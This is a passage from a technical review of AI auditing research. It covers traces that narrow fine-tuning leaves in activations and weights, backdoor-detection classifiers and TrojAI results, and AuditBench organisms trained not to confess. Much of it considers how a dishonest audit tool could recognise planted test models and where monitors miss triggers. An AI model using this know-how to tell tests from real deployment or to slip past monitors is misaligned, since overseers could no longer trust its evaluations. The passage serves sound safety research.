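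In the Gemma model, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but by about as much as it did for control directions. For these controls, the researchers used differences between the reference model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. They did not use random directions because a model hardly responds to changes along most of them, so almost any meaningful direction would seem to have a large effect by comparison. In Gemma, even the chosen controls had an unusually large effect, probably because fine-tuning had moved the whole model far from its reference.

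Other results fit the same account. Training on fewer documents weakened the trace, as did mixing in unrelated text. Most of the 33 organisms were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them, but the trace does not depend on this method. It became slightly stronger when the researchers retrained three models by adjusting all the weights.

This explanation fits the cat-loving model less clearly. Its training data consist of numbers, so a bias towards cats cannot help the model predict them by matching their subject. The causal test covered only models trained on false facts, and Minder and colleagues say that the underlying mechanisms remain unclear.

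If the overfitting account is right, the trace comes from the sameness of the training data and has little to do with the belief itself. The chatbot that picked up its cake advice from scattered web pages would probably not have it. An audit tool built around the lens could then score 91% on model organisms and find nothing in the chatbot. Its developer would have overfitted to artefacts of the tests without intending to. Minder and colleagues warn against treating such organisms as realistic.

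### Hiding the reference model

The lens compares a test model with a reference model, but withholding the reference model does little to stop a tool from using the lens if the test models derive from public ones. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the tool needs only the reference model's five average activations. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, all 20,480 fit in a file smaller than a photograph. The tool's builder could compute them in advance for every popular public model.

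A private reference model would be safer, but a tool that keeps data between audits might be able to reconstruct it. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) cites a method by Horwitz and colleagues that recovers a model's original weights from several LoRA fine-tunes of it. An evaluator who makes twenty test models by LoRA fine-tuning one private model may therefore give the tool enough data to recover that model's weights.

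Minder and colleagues did not systematically study what a tool could do without a reference. Their baseline gives some indication, since it applied Patchscope to the fine-tuned model's average activations alone and mostly found little. The exception was Gemma3 1B after full fine-tuning, where tokens about the planted fact were readable without any subtraction. This is limited evidence because it comes from one small model, but it shows that withholding the reference will not always be enough to hide the traces.

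### Traces in the weights

A tool with access to both models' weights can compare them without running either model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the reference weights from the fine-tuned weights in each layer, $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{ref}}$. They use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which this change most affects the layer's output. They keep the top 20 for each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

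They use these directions to monitor a model in operation. For each direction, the monitor records the range of cosine similarities with the activations on ordinary traffic and flags any text whose similarity falls outside it. The $n$th ordinary text sets a new high or low on a given direction with probability at most about $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, which for 1,280 directions falls to 1% after 256,000 texts.

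Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on language models with backdoors that switch off safety training. They report that it caught 93% to 100% of triggered conversations across nine setups, with false alarms below 1%. In their detailed results, however, it flagged only 27% of prompts and 67% of completed answers for one LoRA model with several triggers. They attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in ordinary traffic. A different set of triggers gave a much better result. On models trained to forget a subject, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about that subject.

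These figures measure how well the monitor detects a suspicious *input*, which is a different task from identifying a test model. The monitor can flag a trigger only when it appears in an input, so it cannot find a backdoor that nobody activates.

The paper's audit of three ordinary chat models bears more directly on whether test models can be recognised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what they had in common. Topics in the summaries included refusals, translation, mathematics, poetry and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In Qwen, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. A separate test confirmed that Qwen used emoji most often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26%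 for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

Ordinary chat training leaves readable traces, although the Activation Difference Lens found almost none. This is probably because the lens averages over unrelated texts and keeps only what is constant, while chat training adds many habits that each appear in their own context. A tool could recognise narrow fine-tuning by checking whether the directions share one theme or cover dozens, but nobody has reported how accurate such a check would be. The themes are also an imperfect record of the training data. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo fine-tuning data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of the directions concerned politics.

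LoRA leaves a simpler sign because it changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, so the rank of the change, $\Delta W$, cannot exceed their width. With a width of 16, the whole change lies in at most 16 directions, apart from small rounding errors, whereas full fine-tuning can spread it over thousands. A tool with the reference weights could confirm this in seconds, whatever the model had learned. The same check would also flag real products, because companies use LoRA too.

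Detection in weight space does not always require subtracting a reference either. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. A tool builder therefore could not rely on detection working without the reference, and an evaluator could not rely on hiding the reference to prevent it.

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), nobody had yet compared weight differences with activation differences. One line of work measured how many triggered inputs a method catches, and the other measured how well an agent describes a model that has no backdoor, so their results can't be compared directly. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting* (2026), which is about recovering the subject of the training data from the model alone, describes an earlier method called Delta Activations.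 This method represented each LoRA fine-tune by how far its final-layer activations had moved on generic prompts. Models trained on the same subject formed clusters, while clustering the raw weights worked poorly. The subject of the training data may therefore be easier to identify from activations than from weights.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) comes closer to recognising test models. It trains a network to predict, from another model's weights, which of those weights fine-tuning has changed. Its best version beat the best competing method by five percentage points. But almost every deployed chatbot has been fine-tuned, so a method for recognising test models would have to distinguish one kind of fine-tuning from another.

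### A difference of kind or of degree

In *narrow finetuning is different*, a post from August 2025, Alex Cloud and Stewart Slocum argue that the two kinds differ in ways that limit what researchers can learn from narrowly trained models. Slocum also trained the false-fact organisms for Minder and colleagues. The post names three main differences:

- *Underspecification.* Narrow data leave most of the model's behaviour out of the training objective, so odd behaviour can develop elsewhere with nothing to correct it.
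- *Salience.* The model comes to overrepresent the concepts in its training data, and they can influence it in contexts where they would normally play no part.
- *Fragility.* Cloud and Slocum suspect, with less evidence, that what a model learns in this way survives changes of context less well.

Slocum wanted to use false facts to test auditing methods, but his models sometimes brought up the facts in conversations only loosely related to them, which made the audits too easy. A tool that can only send queries might recognise such a model by discussing related subjects and noticing what keeps coming up. A behaviour that disappears when the tool rephrases its question could also be a sign. Neither the post nor the later study tested these signs on ordinary models.

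Cloud and Slocum also give reasons to doubt that the difference is so sharp. The post-training of leading models is probably much narrower than their pretraining, and customers can use OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a model on one narrow task and deploy it. They add that if a future model tends to scheme, that tendency might be salient in the model even in unrelated situations. Some narrowly trained organisms would then be realistic. A reader of the post replied that every known training method except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that leading models show the same odd salience and fragility.

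ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins supports the reader's point, since a reward meant for one personality spread the habit across the product. The weak traces in the image models also suggest that test models and real targets differ only in degree. If so, some real targets will look like tests. If a company fine-tunes a public model only on insurance claims, the product may have one obvious theme, and a dishonest tool that relied on this sign would mistake it for a test. The tool would give false reports mainly about general-purpose chatbots.

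## Classifiers that separate backdoored models from clean ones

The study of activation traces had only six ordinary models for comparison. Backdoor researchers have used far more, because the small networks they usually study take between a few seconds and ten hours to train. They train a classifier on backdoored and clean models, run it on new ones and count the errors. These error counts are the most direct measurement so far of how recognisable planted models are, although most of the figures date from 2019 to 2024 and few concern language models.

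Researchers usually report the result as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the AUROC is $A$, then at some cutoff the share of backdoored models flagged is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$ higher than the share of clean models flagged. By the rule given earlier, an AUROC of 0.97 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.75 between the two groups.

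### Learning which inputs to send

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built a classifier that only needs to query the model. They called the method Meta Neural Trojan Detection, and it works as follows:

1. The experimenter trains 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow" models on the same task as the target. Each backdoored one has its own randomly drawn trigger, false label and share of poisoned training data.
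2. The experimenter feeds ten inputs, at first random noise, to every shadow model and joins the answers into one list. A model that recognises handwritten digits returns ten scores per input, so its list has 100 numbers.
3. A small network learns to predict from this list whether a model has a backdoor. Gradient descent adjusts the ten inputs at the same time, so that they bring out the differences between backdoored and clean models.
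4. The experimenter sends the ten finished inputs to the target and classifies its answers.

The triggers follow the formula for stamped images given earlier, with an added transparency $\alpha$:

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha x\big)$$

Here $m$ marks the trigger's location and $t$ is its pattern. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the trigger covers the whole picture, a trigger of brightness 1 changes a pixel's brightness from 0.5 to 0.55, a difference that is hard to see.

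Shadow models do not have to be good at their task. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 2% of the available data and the targets on 50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean shadow models had 39% accuracy and the clean targets 61%. The classifier still reached an average AUROC of 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack, ranging from 0.89 on film reviews to more than 0.99 on handwritten digits. Preparing the digit classifier took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a new model then took about 3 milliseconds, so an audit tool could include such a check with almost no added time.

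Training on examples of backdoored models mattered a great deal. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of their classifier on clean models only, it did no better than chance on two of the nine combinations but was nearly perfect on another. A tool builder who wants to recognise test models would therefore benefit from examples of them, which are available in public collections.

### Reading the weights alone

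Some classifiers test for a sign that a backdoor ought to leave. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights for each possible label. A trigger that works on any picture has to push every kind of input towards one label, and this tends to leave unusually large positive weights in that label's row. An examiner can find such a row by summing the weights in each row and applying Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme sum and its neighbour by the range of all the sums. For sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0, the result is 2.7/3.0 = 0.9, which marks the last row as an outlier. The paper reports a false positive rate below 4%.

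Other classifiers use any feature that separates the two groups. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) first expected backdoored models to have larger weights overall, since they must react strongly to a small trigger. In one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights was useless for detection, but a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately correctly labelled 64% of new models. The researchers concede that they have no strong justification for why these features should work, so it is unclear whether the features reflect the backdoor or the way the models were made.

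Their main method treats every weight as a possible clue. It subtracts the reference model's weights if there is one, rescales the result, and keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate the training models on their own. If $\theta$ is the list of these weights, the estimated probability of a backdoor is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}\theta + b)}},$$

where training sets the coefficients $w$ and the constant $b$.

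The method has trouble with models that start from different random weights, because the same hidden unit can end up anywhere in its layer. Huster and colleagues addressed this by sorting each layer's weights by value, which raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic sign classifiers. Sorting usually reduced accuracy only slightly on fine-tuned models, so shuffling the hidden units would do little to disguise those models either.

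The classifier generally needs about 50 training models for each architecture. AuditBench has 56 planted models of a single architecture, and a builder could fine-tune ordinary models for comparison. But Huster and colleagues did not test the method on anything as large as a 70-billion-parameter language model.

### The TrojAI rounds

The largest collection of such experiments comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019. The standards institute NIST ran most of the testing. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored. The smallest have a few layers and the largest have 9 billion parameters.

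In each round, NIST published some labelled models for training and kept others on its own machines. Research teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which ran on those machines without internet access. In later rounds, NIST released fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that did not depend on a particular training set.

Most of the detectors were either weight classifiers, described above, or trigger inversion methods, which try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a change to the input that makes the model misbehave. The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach.

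| Round | Date | Task | Weight classifiers | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2020–21 | Image classification | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| 5–8 | 2021 | Language tasks, small models | – | 0.92–0.95 |
| 9 | Jan 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 10 | Aug 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Sep 2022 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 12 | Dec 2022 | Malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
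| 13 | Feb 2023 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Jul 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Aug 2023 | Question answering | 0.97 | – |
| 16 | Aug 2023 | Game-playing agents | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Nov 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Feb 2024 | Malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 19 | Apr 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Weight classifiers separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly in several rounds without running the models. They would still have worked without the reference model. When Huster and colleagues left out the subtraction step, their AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger models, since one team found that detection became less accurate as models grew. However, larger models also have more weights to choose from, so a classifier needs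 more training examples.

Two methods achieved a perfect score on large language models in round 19. One reconstructs the response that the backdoor produces, and the other searches for pairs of phrases that the model seems to have memorised together. Neither is a classifier trained on many planted and clean models, and the round had only 12 training models to train one on. If half of the 12 test models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of separating the groups perfectly, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But six backdoored models would be too few to estimate how often a method would miss one.

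Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about language models than one might expect from this score. They call backdoors in such models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They also note that detection is significantly easier when many models are fine-tuned from a single source. NIST made all its large language models by fine-tuning because training from scratch would have cost too much. Model organisms such as those in AuditBench share this weakness.

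### New triggers, architectures and rounds

A classifier that has learned to detect backdoors should still work when somebody makes the models differently. If it has learned the traces of one production process, it should fail. Several experiments changed some part of the process between training and testing:

| Classifier | What differed in the new models | AUROC on familiar models | AUROC on new models |
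|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Shape of the trigger | 0.92 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor added by retraining a finished model | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Source of the training photographs | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Xu and colleagues, dogs and cats | Architecture | not reported | 0.81–0.90 |
| Huster and colleagues, pictures of clothes | Type of trigger | above 0.95 | 0.83–1.00 |
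| Huster and colleagues, TrojAI round 13 | Triggers and mix of models | not reported | 0.51–0.56 |

New triggers and a new way of planting them made little difference to the query-based classifier's results. This suggests that it detects some effect of having a backdoor that doesn't depend on the trigger or how it was planted. The results for new architectures are lower, but the researchers also trained the classifier for that test on far fewer shadow models. Without a figure for familiar architectures on the same task, there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the change of architecture.

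The clearest failure was in round 13, where Huster and colleagues' linear classifier did little better than guessing on object detectors, after reaching 0.96 on them in round 10. The training and test models differed more in round 13. Trigger inversion reached 0.93 in the same round, so the backdoors were detectable, and the linear classifier had apparently learned a pattern specific to its training models. That pattern was not necessarily an artefact of how the models were produced, because a different type of trigger might change different weights. Another team's weight classifier scored 0.75, so the weights still contained some usable information.

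NIST also ran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the image classifiers from the other two rounds. One team's round 4 detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. Another team's did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3. The second team's early entries had scored very well on the published training models and badly on the hidden ones, but its later entries reduced the gap. Detectors thus overfitted to a set of manufactured models even though their builders were trying to find backdoors, and testing on hidden models exposed the overfitting.

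Transfer worked best between game-playing agents. One classifier measured how strongly an agent's decisions depended on each part of its observations. Clean agents reacted against lava in their path, but a backdoored agent might not. The classifier scored 0.99 in round 14 and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on the new environments of round 16. In this case the researchers could explain why a missing reaction would accompany a backdoor, which may be why the classifier still worked in the new environments.

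### Planted against clean

All these experiments compare planted models with clean ones from the same laboratory. Xu and colleagues trained their clean target models with identical settings except for the starting weights, and the TrojAI evaluators produced both the clean and the backdoored models for their rounds. The results therefore do not measure how well a tool could separate test models from deployed ones. That task could be easier, because signs shared by every laboratory model, such as a small size or a standard dataset, cannot help a classifier in these experiments but could help a tool recognise a test model. It could also be harder, because companies' models vary much more than a laboratory's clean ones, and some might resemble backdoored models by chance.

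A high AUROC is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be responding to the backdoor itself or to how the model was produced, and only the second would count as recognising a test. Trigger inversion offers a way to check, because the evaluator can add the reconstructed trigger to an input and see how the model responds. Reese and colleagues note that a weight classifier returns only a probability, with no trigger as evidence. An evaluator who receives a score of 0.98 cannot tell whether the classifier detected the backdoor or the production process.

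Reese and colleagues had to deal with a third possibility, that detectors were picking up ordinary mistakes. A badly trained network that often confuses two labels can look as if it has a backdoor. NIST therefore kept only models that met an accuracy standard and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network that has no backdoor. False alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme. Xu and colleagues found that training backdoored models to resemble clean ones also sharply reduces detection.

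The programme also found flaws that nobody had planted. Networks sometimes learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. Models with natural trojans are closer to real audit targets than any clean model is, because they have a flaw similar to a planted one that nobody put there. A classifier that responds to the flaw should flag both kinds of trojan, while one that responds to the planting should flag only the planted kind. An experimenter could also train a classifier to separate natural from planted trojans that have the same effect. Its accuracy would give a lower limit on the distance between the two kinds, which is the distance relevant to missed flaws, at least for image classifiers.

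## The same planted behaviour installed by different training recipes

An experimenter can separate the effect of a behaviour from the effect of planting it by keeping the behaviour fixed and varying the training recipe. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained three harmless quirks into small language models, using seven recipes for each quirk, and measured how easily four interpretability tools could find them.

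### Seven recipes for three quirks

One group of models holds eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F. Another prefers Italian dishes when a user asks about food, and the third brings up submarines in conversations about military matters. The researchers installed the quirks in four basic ways:

- *Integrated preference training* changes some of the data in one stage of the model's original training and then repeats that stage.
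- *Later preference training* shows the finished model pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which only one has the quirk, and trains it to favour that one.
- *Transcript training* has the finished model imitate answers that show the quirk.
- *Document training* has the finished model learn from news articles, advertisements and other texts that contain the quirk indirectly.

Each method that starts from the finished model has two versions, one trained on quirk data alone and one on quirk data plus an equal amount of unrelated data. The integrated method brings the total to seven recipes.

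The integrated recipe is new and is meant to be realistic. It was possible because one of the two base models, OLMo 2 1B, has public training data. The researchers took the version of OLMo from before its preference stage and repeated that stage on about 378,000 pairs of answers, of which fewer than 2.5% carried the quirk. For the Italian food models, a language model rewrote the preferred answer in about 1.2% of the pairs. The result approximates a chatbot whose ordinary training data happened to favour Italian food. By contrast, 224 documents were enough to install the same preference in the finished model. The other base model, Gemma 3 1B, went through OLMo's preference stage instead of its own, so only the OLMo versions repeat part of a model's original training.

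Seven recipes, three quirks and two base models give 42 organisms. Another 14 are repeats with the training data in a different order, and five more were trained on newly generated data, which brings the total to 61.

A model that mentions submarines in every answer is easier to detect than one that seldom does, whichever training recipe was used. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 test prompts, the OLMo models gave false cake facts in 23% to 31% of answers and favoured Italian food in 9% to 15%. The submarine models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75% to 81%, although unmodified OLMo did so in 21%. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average.

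The researchers also tested whether a language model could guess the quirk from ordinary answers. It made some progress with the document-trained OLMo submarine models, so the researchers left all document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

The most elaborate of the four tools is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. The researchers ran each organism and its reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and inserted the differences into the oracle, which described them. Another language model, which had not been told the quirk, read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed what the training had changed. Judges who knew the quirk then marked the guesses. An organism's score is the share of favourable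 verdicts at whichever of two layers gave the better result.

Steering worked much as it did with the Activation Difference Lens. The logit lens converts an activation difference directly into word probabilities, and the Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for how a model's internal representation changes between layers. For both lenses, a judge picked out the words related to the quirk, and the score is their combined probability.

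The three OLMo versions of the submarine quirk below illustrate the range. Here, later preference training and transcript training used only quirk data, whereas integrated training always includes the rest of the original data.

| Recipe | Answers that mention submarines | Logit lens, last layer but one | Logit lens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated preference training | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
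| Later preference training | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcript training | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

The transcript-trained model mentioned submarines slightly less often than the integrated one, but in its last layer the logit lens gave twenty times as much probability to submarine-related words. One layer earlier, the transcript-trained model was the least readable of the three. An evaluator who looked at only one of these layers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model organism was harder.

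The ranking of the recipes also changed with the quirk. The logit lens found the most in the cake models trained on documents, at about 2%, and no more than about 0.2% in the other cake models. Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. Under the activation oracle and steering, OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food but clearly different ones for cakes.

The integrated recipe was the most consistent, scoring lowest or second lowest under the activation oracle and steering for nearly every quirk on both base models. Szablewski and colleagues mention one exception, the Italian food models under the logit lens, but the evidence for it is weak. The integrated model's high score there comes from the middle layer, where all the readings for that quirk fall within their noise estimate.

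The reason integrated training makes a quirk harder to find is less certain. The quirk may spread more thinly through a model when its training examples are mixed with hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones. The method of comparison may also contribute. The main results compare each organism with an ancestor, and an integrated model's ancestor must predate the whole preference stage. The difference between them therefore includes everything else the model learned in that stage, whereas for a later recipe it includes little besides the quirk.

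Two further experiments changed the data but kept the recipe. In the first, the researchers retrained the submarine models on wholly synthetic examples instead of examples adapted from existing collections. The models mentioned submarines about as often as before, but the tools generally found less in them, by varying amounts. In the second, the researchers trained the cake models three times with the same data in different orders, and the scores hardly moved. This indicates that the differences between recipes are not accidents of a single training run. However, the cake quirk was hard to read throughout, so its scores had little room to vary.

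Much of the difference between recipes depends on having the reference model. The activation oracle's scores on the Italian food models varied greatly by recipe with the reference, but were about equal without it. The tools also performed worse overall without a reference. The researchers tried sparse autoencoders on Gemma, but even with a reference these produced a signal above the noise for only one of twelve organisms, and the main results omit this method.

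### Learning a quirk from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 organisms by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher". The teachers were every organism in the main set of recipes, plus unmodified models prompted to show a quirk. The student always started from the other base model, so an OLMo teacher had Gemma students, to guard against subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait through hidden signals in the training data.

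The activation oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of verdicts on trained organisms, but in only 16.3% of verdicts on students of trained teachers. Students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, so weaker behaviour does not explain the gap. The teacher's recipe mattered as well:

| Teacher's recipe | Oracle's success on students |
|---|---|
| Preference training (integrated or later) | 5.6% |
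| Documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

The integrated organisms themselves scored 10.8%, while students of teachers with later preference training scored 6.0%. Szablewski and colleagues recommend these students to benchmark developers as test cases because they are difficult and need far less computing than repeating a whole stage of training.

They suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read partly because their training data are written in an unnatural style. A student is instead trained only on its teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears amid the teacher's usual way of writing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. In the table, how readable the students became still depended on the teacher's recipe, even though they learned only from its answers and it had a different architecture. The answers must therefore contain some trace of the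 recipe. A tool limited to queries might conceivably find that trace, which would be inconvenient for an evaluator.

All these models have about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deliberate deception. AuditBench makes the comparison on a larger model with more worrying behaviours, but with less control.

### AuditBench's four recipes

AuditBench's 56 organisms cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two ways of training the model not to confess to them. Each transcript-trained model learned from 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Each document-trained model learned from 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

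Many of the models then admitted their behaviour when asked. To stop this, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to extract confessions and another language model to rewrite the answers without them. Supervised fine-tuning, the weaker version of the training, taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), the stronger version, also taught them to avoid the original confessions. KTO produced fewer confessions, and document-trained models still confessed more readily than transcript-trained ones.

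The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the organism, and in most experiments it had one other tool. After investigating, it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, since a list of ten common faults would sometimes be right by luck.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a helper model to write up to 100 varied inputs, collected the organism's responses and returned them all at once:

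| Tool | What the organism has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with helper | Continue raw text outside any chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | Write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | Continue an answer that somebody else began | 51.6% |

None of the three reads activations. The five tools that do helped mainly on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

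Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest recipe (documents with weaker training against confession) and 22.2% on the hardest (transcripts with KTO). On the hardest recipe, nine of the twelve tools gave lower success rates than chat alone. Unlike Szablewski and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues did not equalise how strongly the organisms show their behaviour, so some of the spread could come from differences in that strength rather than in how well the recipes hide the behaviour.

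### From a tool's output to an auditor's conclusion

An agent can reach the wrong answer even when a tool shows it good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

One cause is that the agent neglected a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without the helper, it never used text completion. Another is that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. The remaining cause is that the agent failed to interpret the evidence it had. For example, one model organism cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the visible test cases. A sparse autoencoder returned entries about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the truth, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles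 and code.

Evidence from interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent find the planted behaviour. On one model organism, whose planted behaviour is scepticism of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle.

Because of this gap, the success rate depends on both the tool and the agent reading its output. If an audit misses a planted behaviour, the agent may have failed to understand accurate output from the tool. An evaluator who suspects that the tool is misleading would need to check the tool's output before drawing any conclusion from the agent's.

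### Organisms that may not show their behaviour

An answer key records what researchers trained an organism to do, but the training may not have worked. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, needed organisms that clearly showed their behaviour, so they set two criteria in advance. An organism had to show the behaviour more than half the time on prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the unmodified model did, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

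Only seven of the 13 screened AuditBench organisms passed. The six that failed included those trained to flatter users, to agree with users' mistakes and to be secretly loyal to Russia. All 13 were transcript-trained KTO models, based on Qwen 3 14B, that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the main collection. The check did not include the 70-billion-parameter Llama models used for the tool rankings.

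Failing the check does not prove that a behaviour is absent. An organism that showed its behaviour in 45% of answers would fail, and so would one whose base model already behaved similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues, using longer conversations and a different scoring scale, had found that the Qwen organisms did display their behaviours. The definitions can differ too. AuditBench's flattery model is supposed to flatter users sensibly and appropriately, and a model could easily do that without giving the undeserved praise of poor work that Kane and colleagues looked for.

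Still, a disagreement over six organisms in 13 is large enough to affect a test of a tool. If an organism labelled "secret loyalty" gives much the same answers as its base model and has no hidden loyalty either, a tool that correctly reports nothing unusual will be marked wrong, while a tool that recognises the organism's file and looks up the label will be marked right.

### Reading the model or asking it

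AuditBench's best tools worked by drawing text out of the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to test what access to a model's internals adds. It uses 720 organisms, based on Gemma 2 2B and trained to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a particular car. Each input lists ten facts, and the right answer follows from a randomly drawn rule that uses between one and four of them.

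The organisms differed in how they were trained to explain their decisions. One third learned to give their true reasons, another third learned to confidently give false reasons that cited only facts the rule ignores, and the rest received no training in explanation. A language model received ten of an organism's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second language model applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of the organism's decisions that it predicted correctly.

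When the organisms gave true reasons for their decisions, asking for those reasons worked at least as well as any tool that read their internals. When they gave false reasons or none, gradient-based tools, which here measured how sensitive the decision was to each fact, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. According to the researchers' analysis, this is because the scores from those tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values, and gave little information about which facts mattered to the decision.

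Zhong and colleagues also put a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given information, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

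$I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision beyond what the auditor already has. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool cannot help. A benchmark whose organisms readily reveal their rules can therefore make a good internal tool look useless. It can also make a poor tool look good, if the tool mainly prompts the model to reveal what a simple question would have revealed.

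Pando also removes an advantage that internal tools have on many other organisms. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that tend to reveal the subject of the training, which is most of the answer if the planted behaviour is a belief about cakes. In Pando, the subject is obvious from every input, and the auditor has to find out which facts decide the outcome. This may be one reason the gains are so small, although Pando's models and tasks differ from those of the other studies in many other ways.

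### A score for the tool and the recipe together

If a benchmark contains several recipes, its overall score is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_r w_r\, s_r,$$

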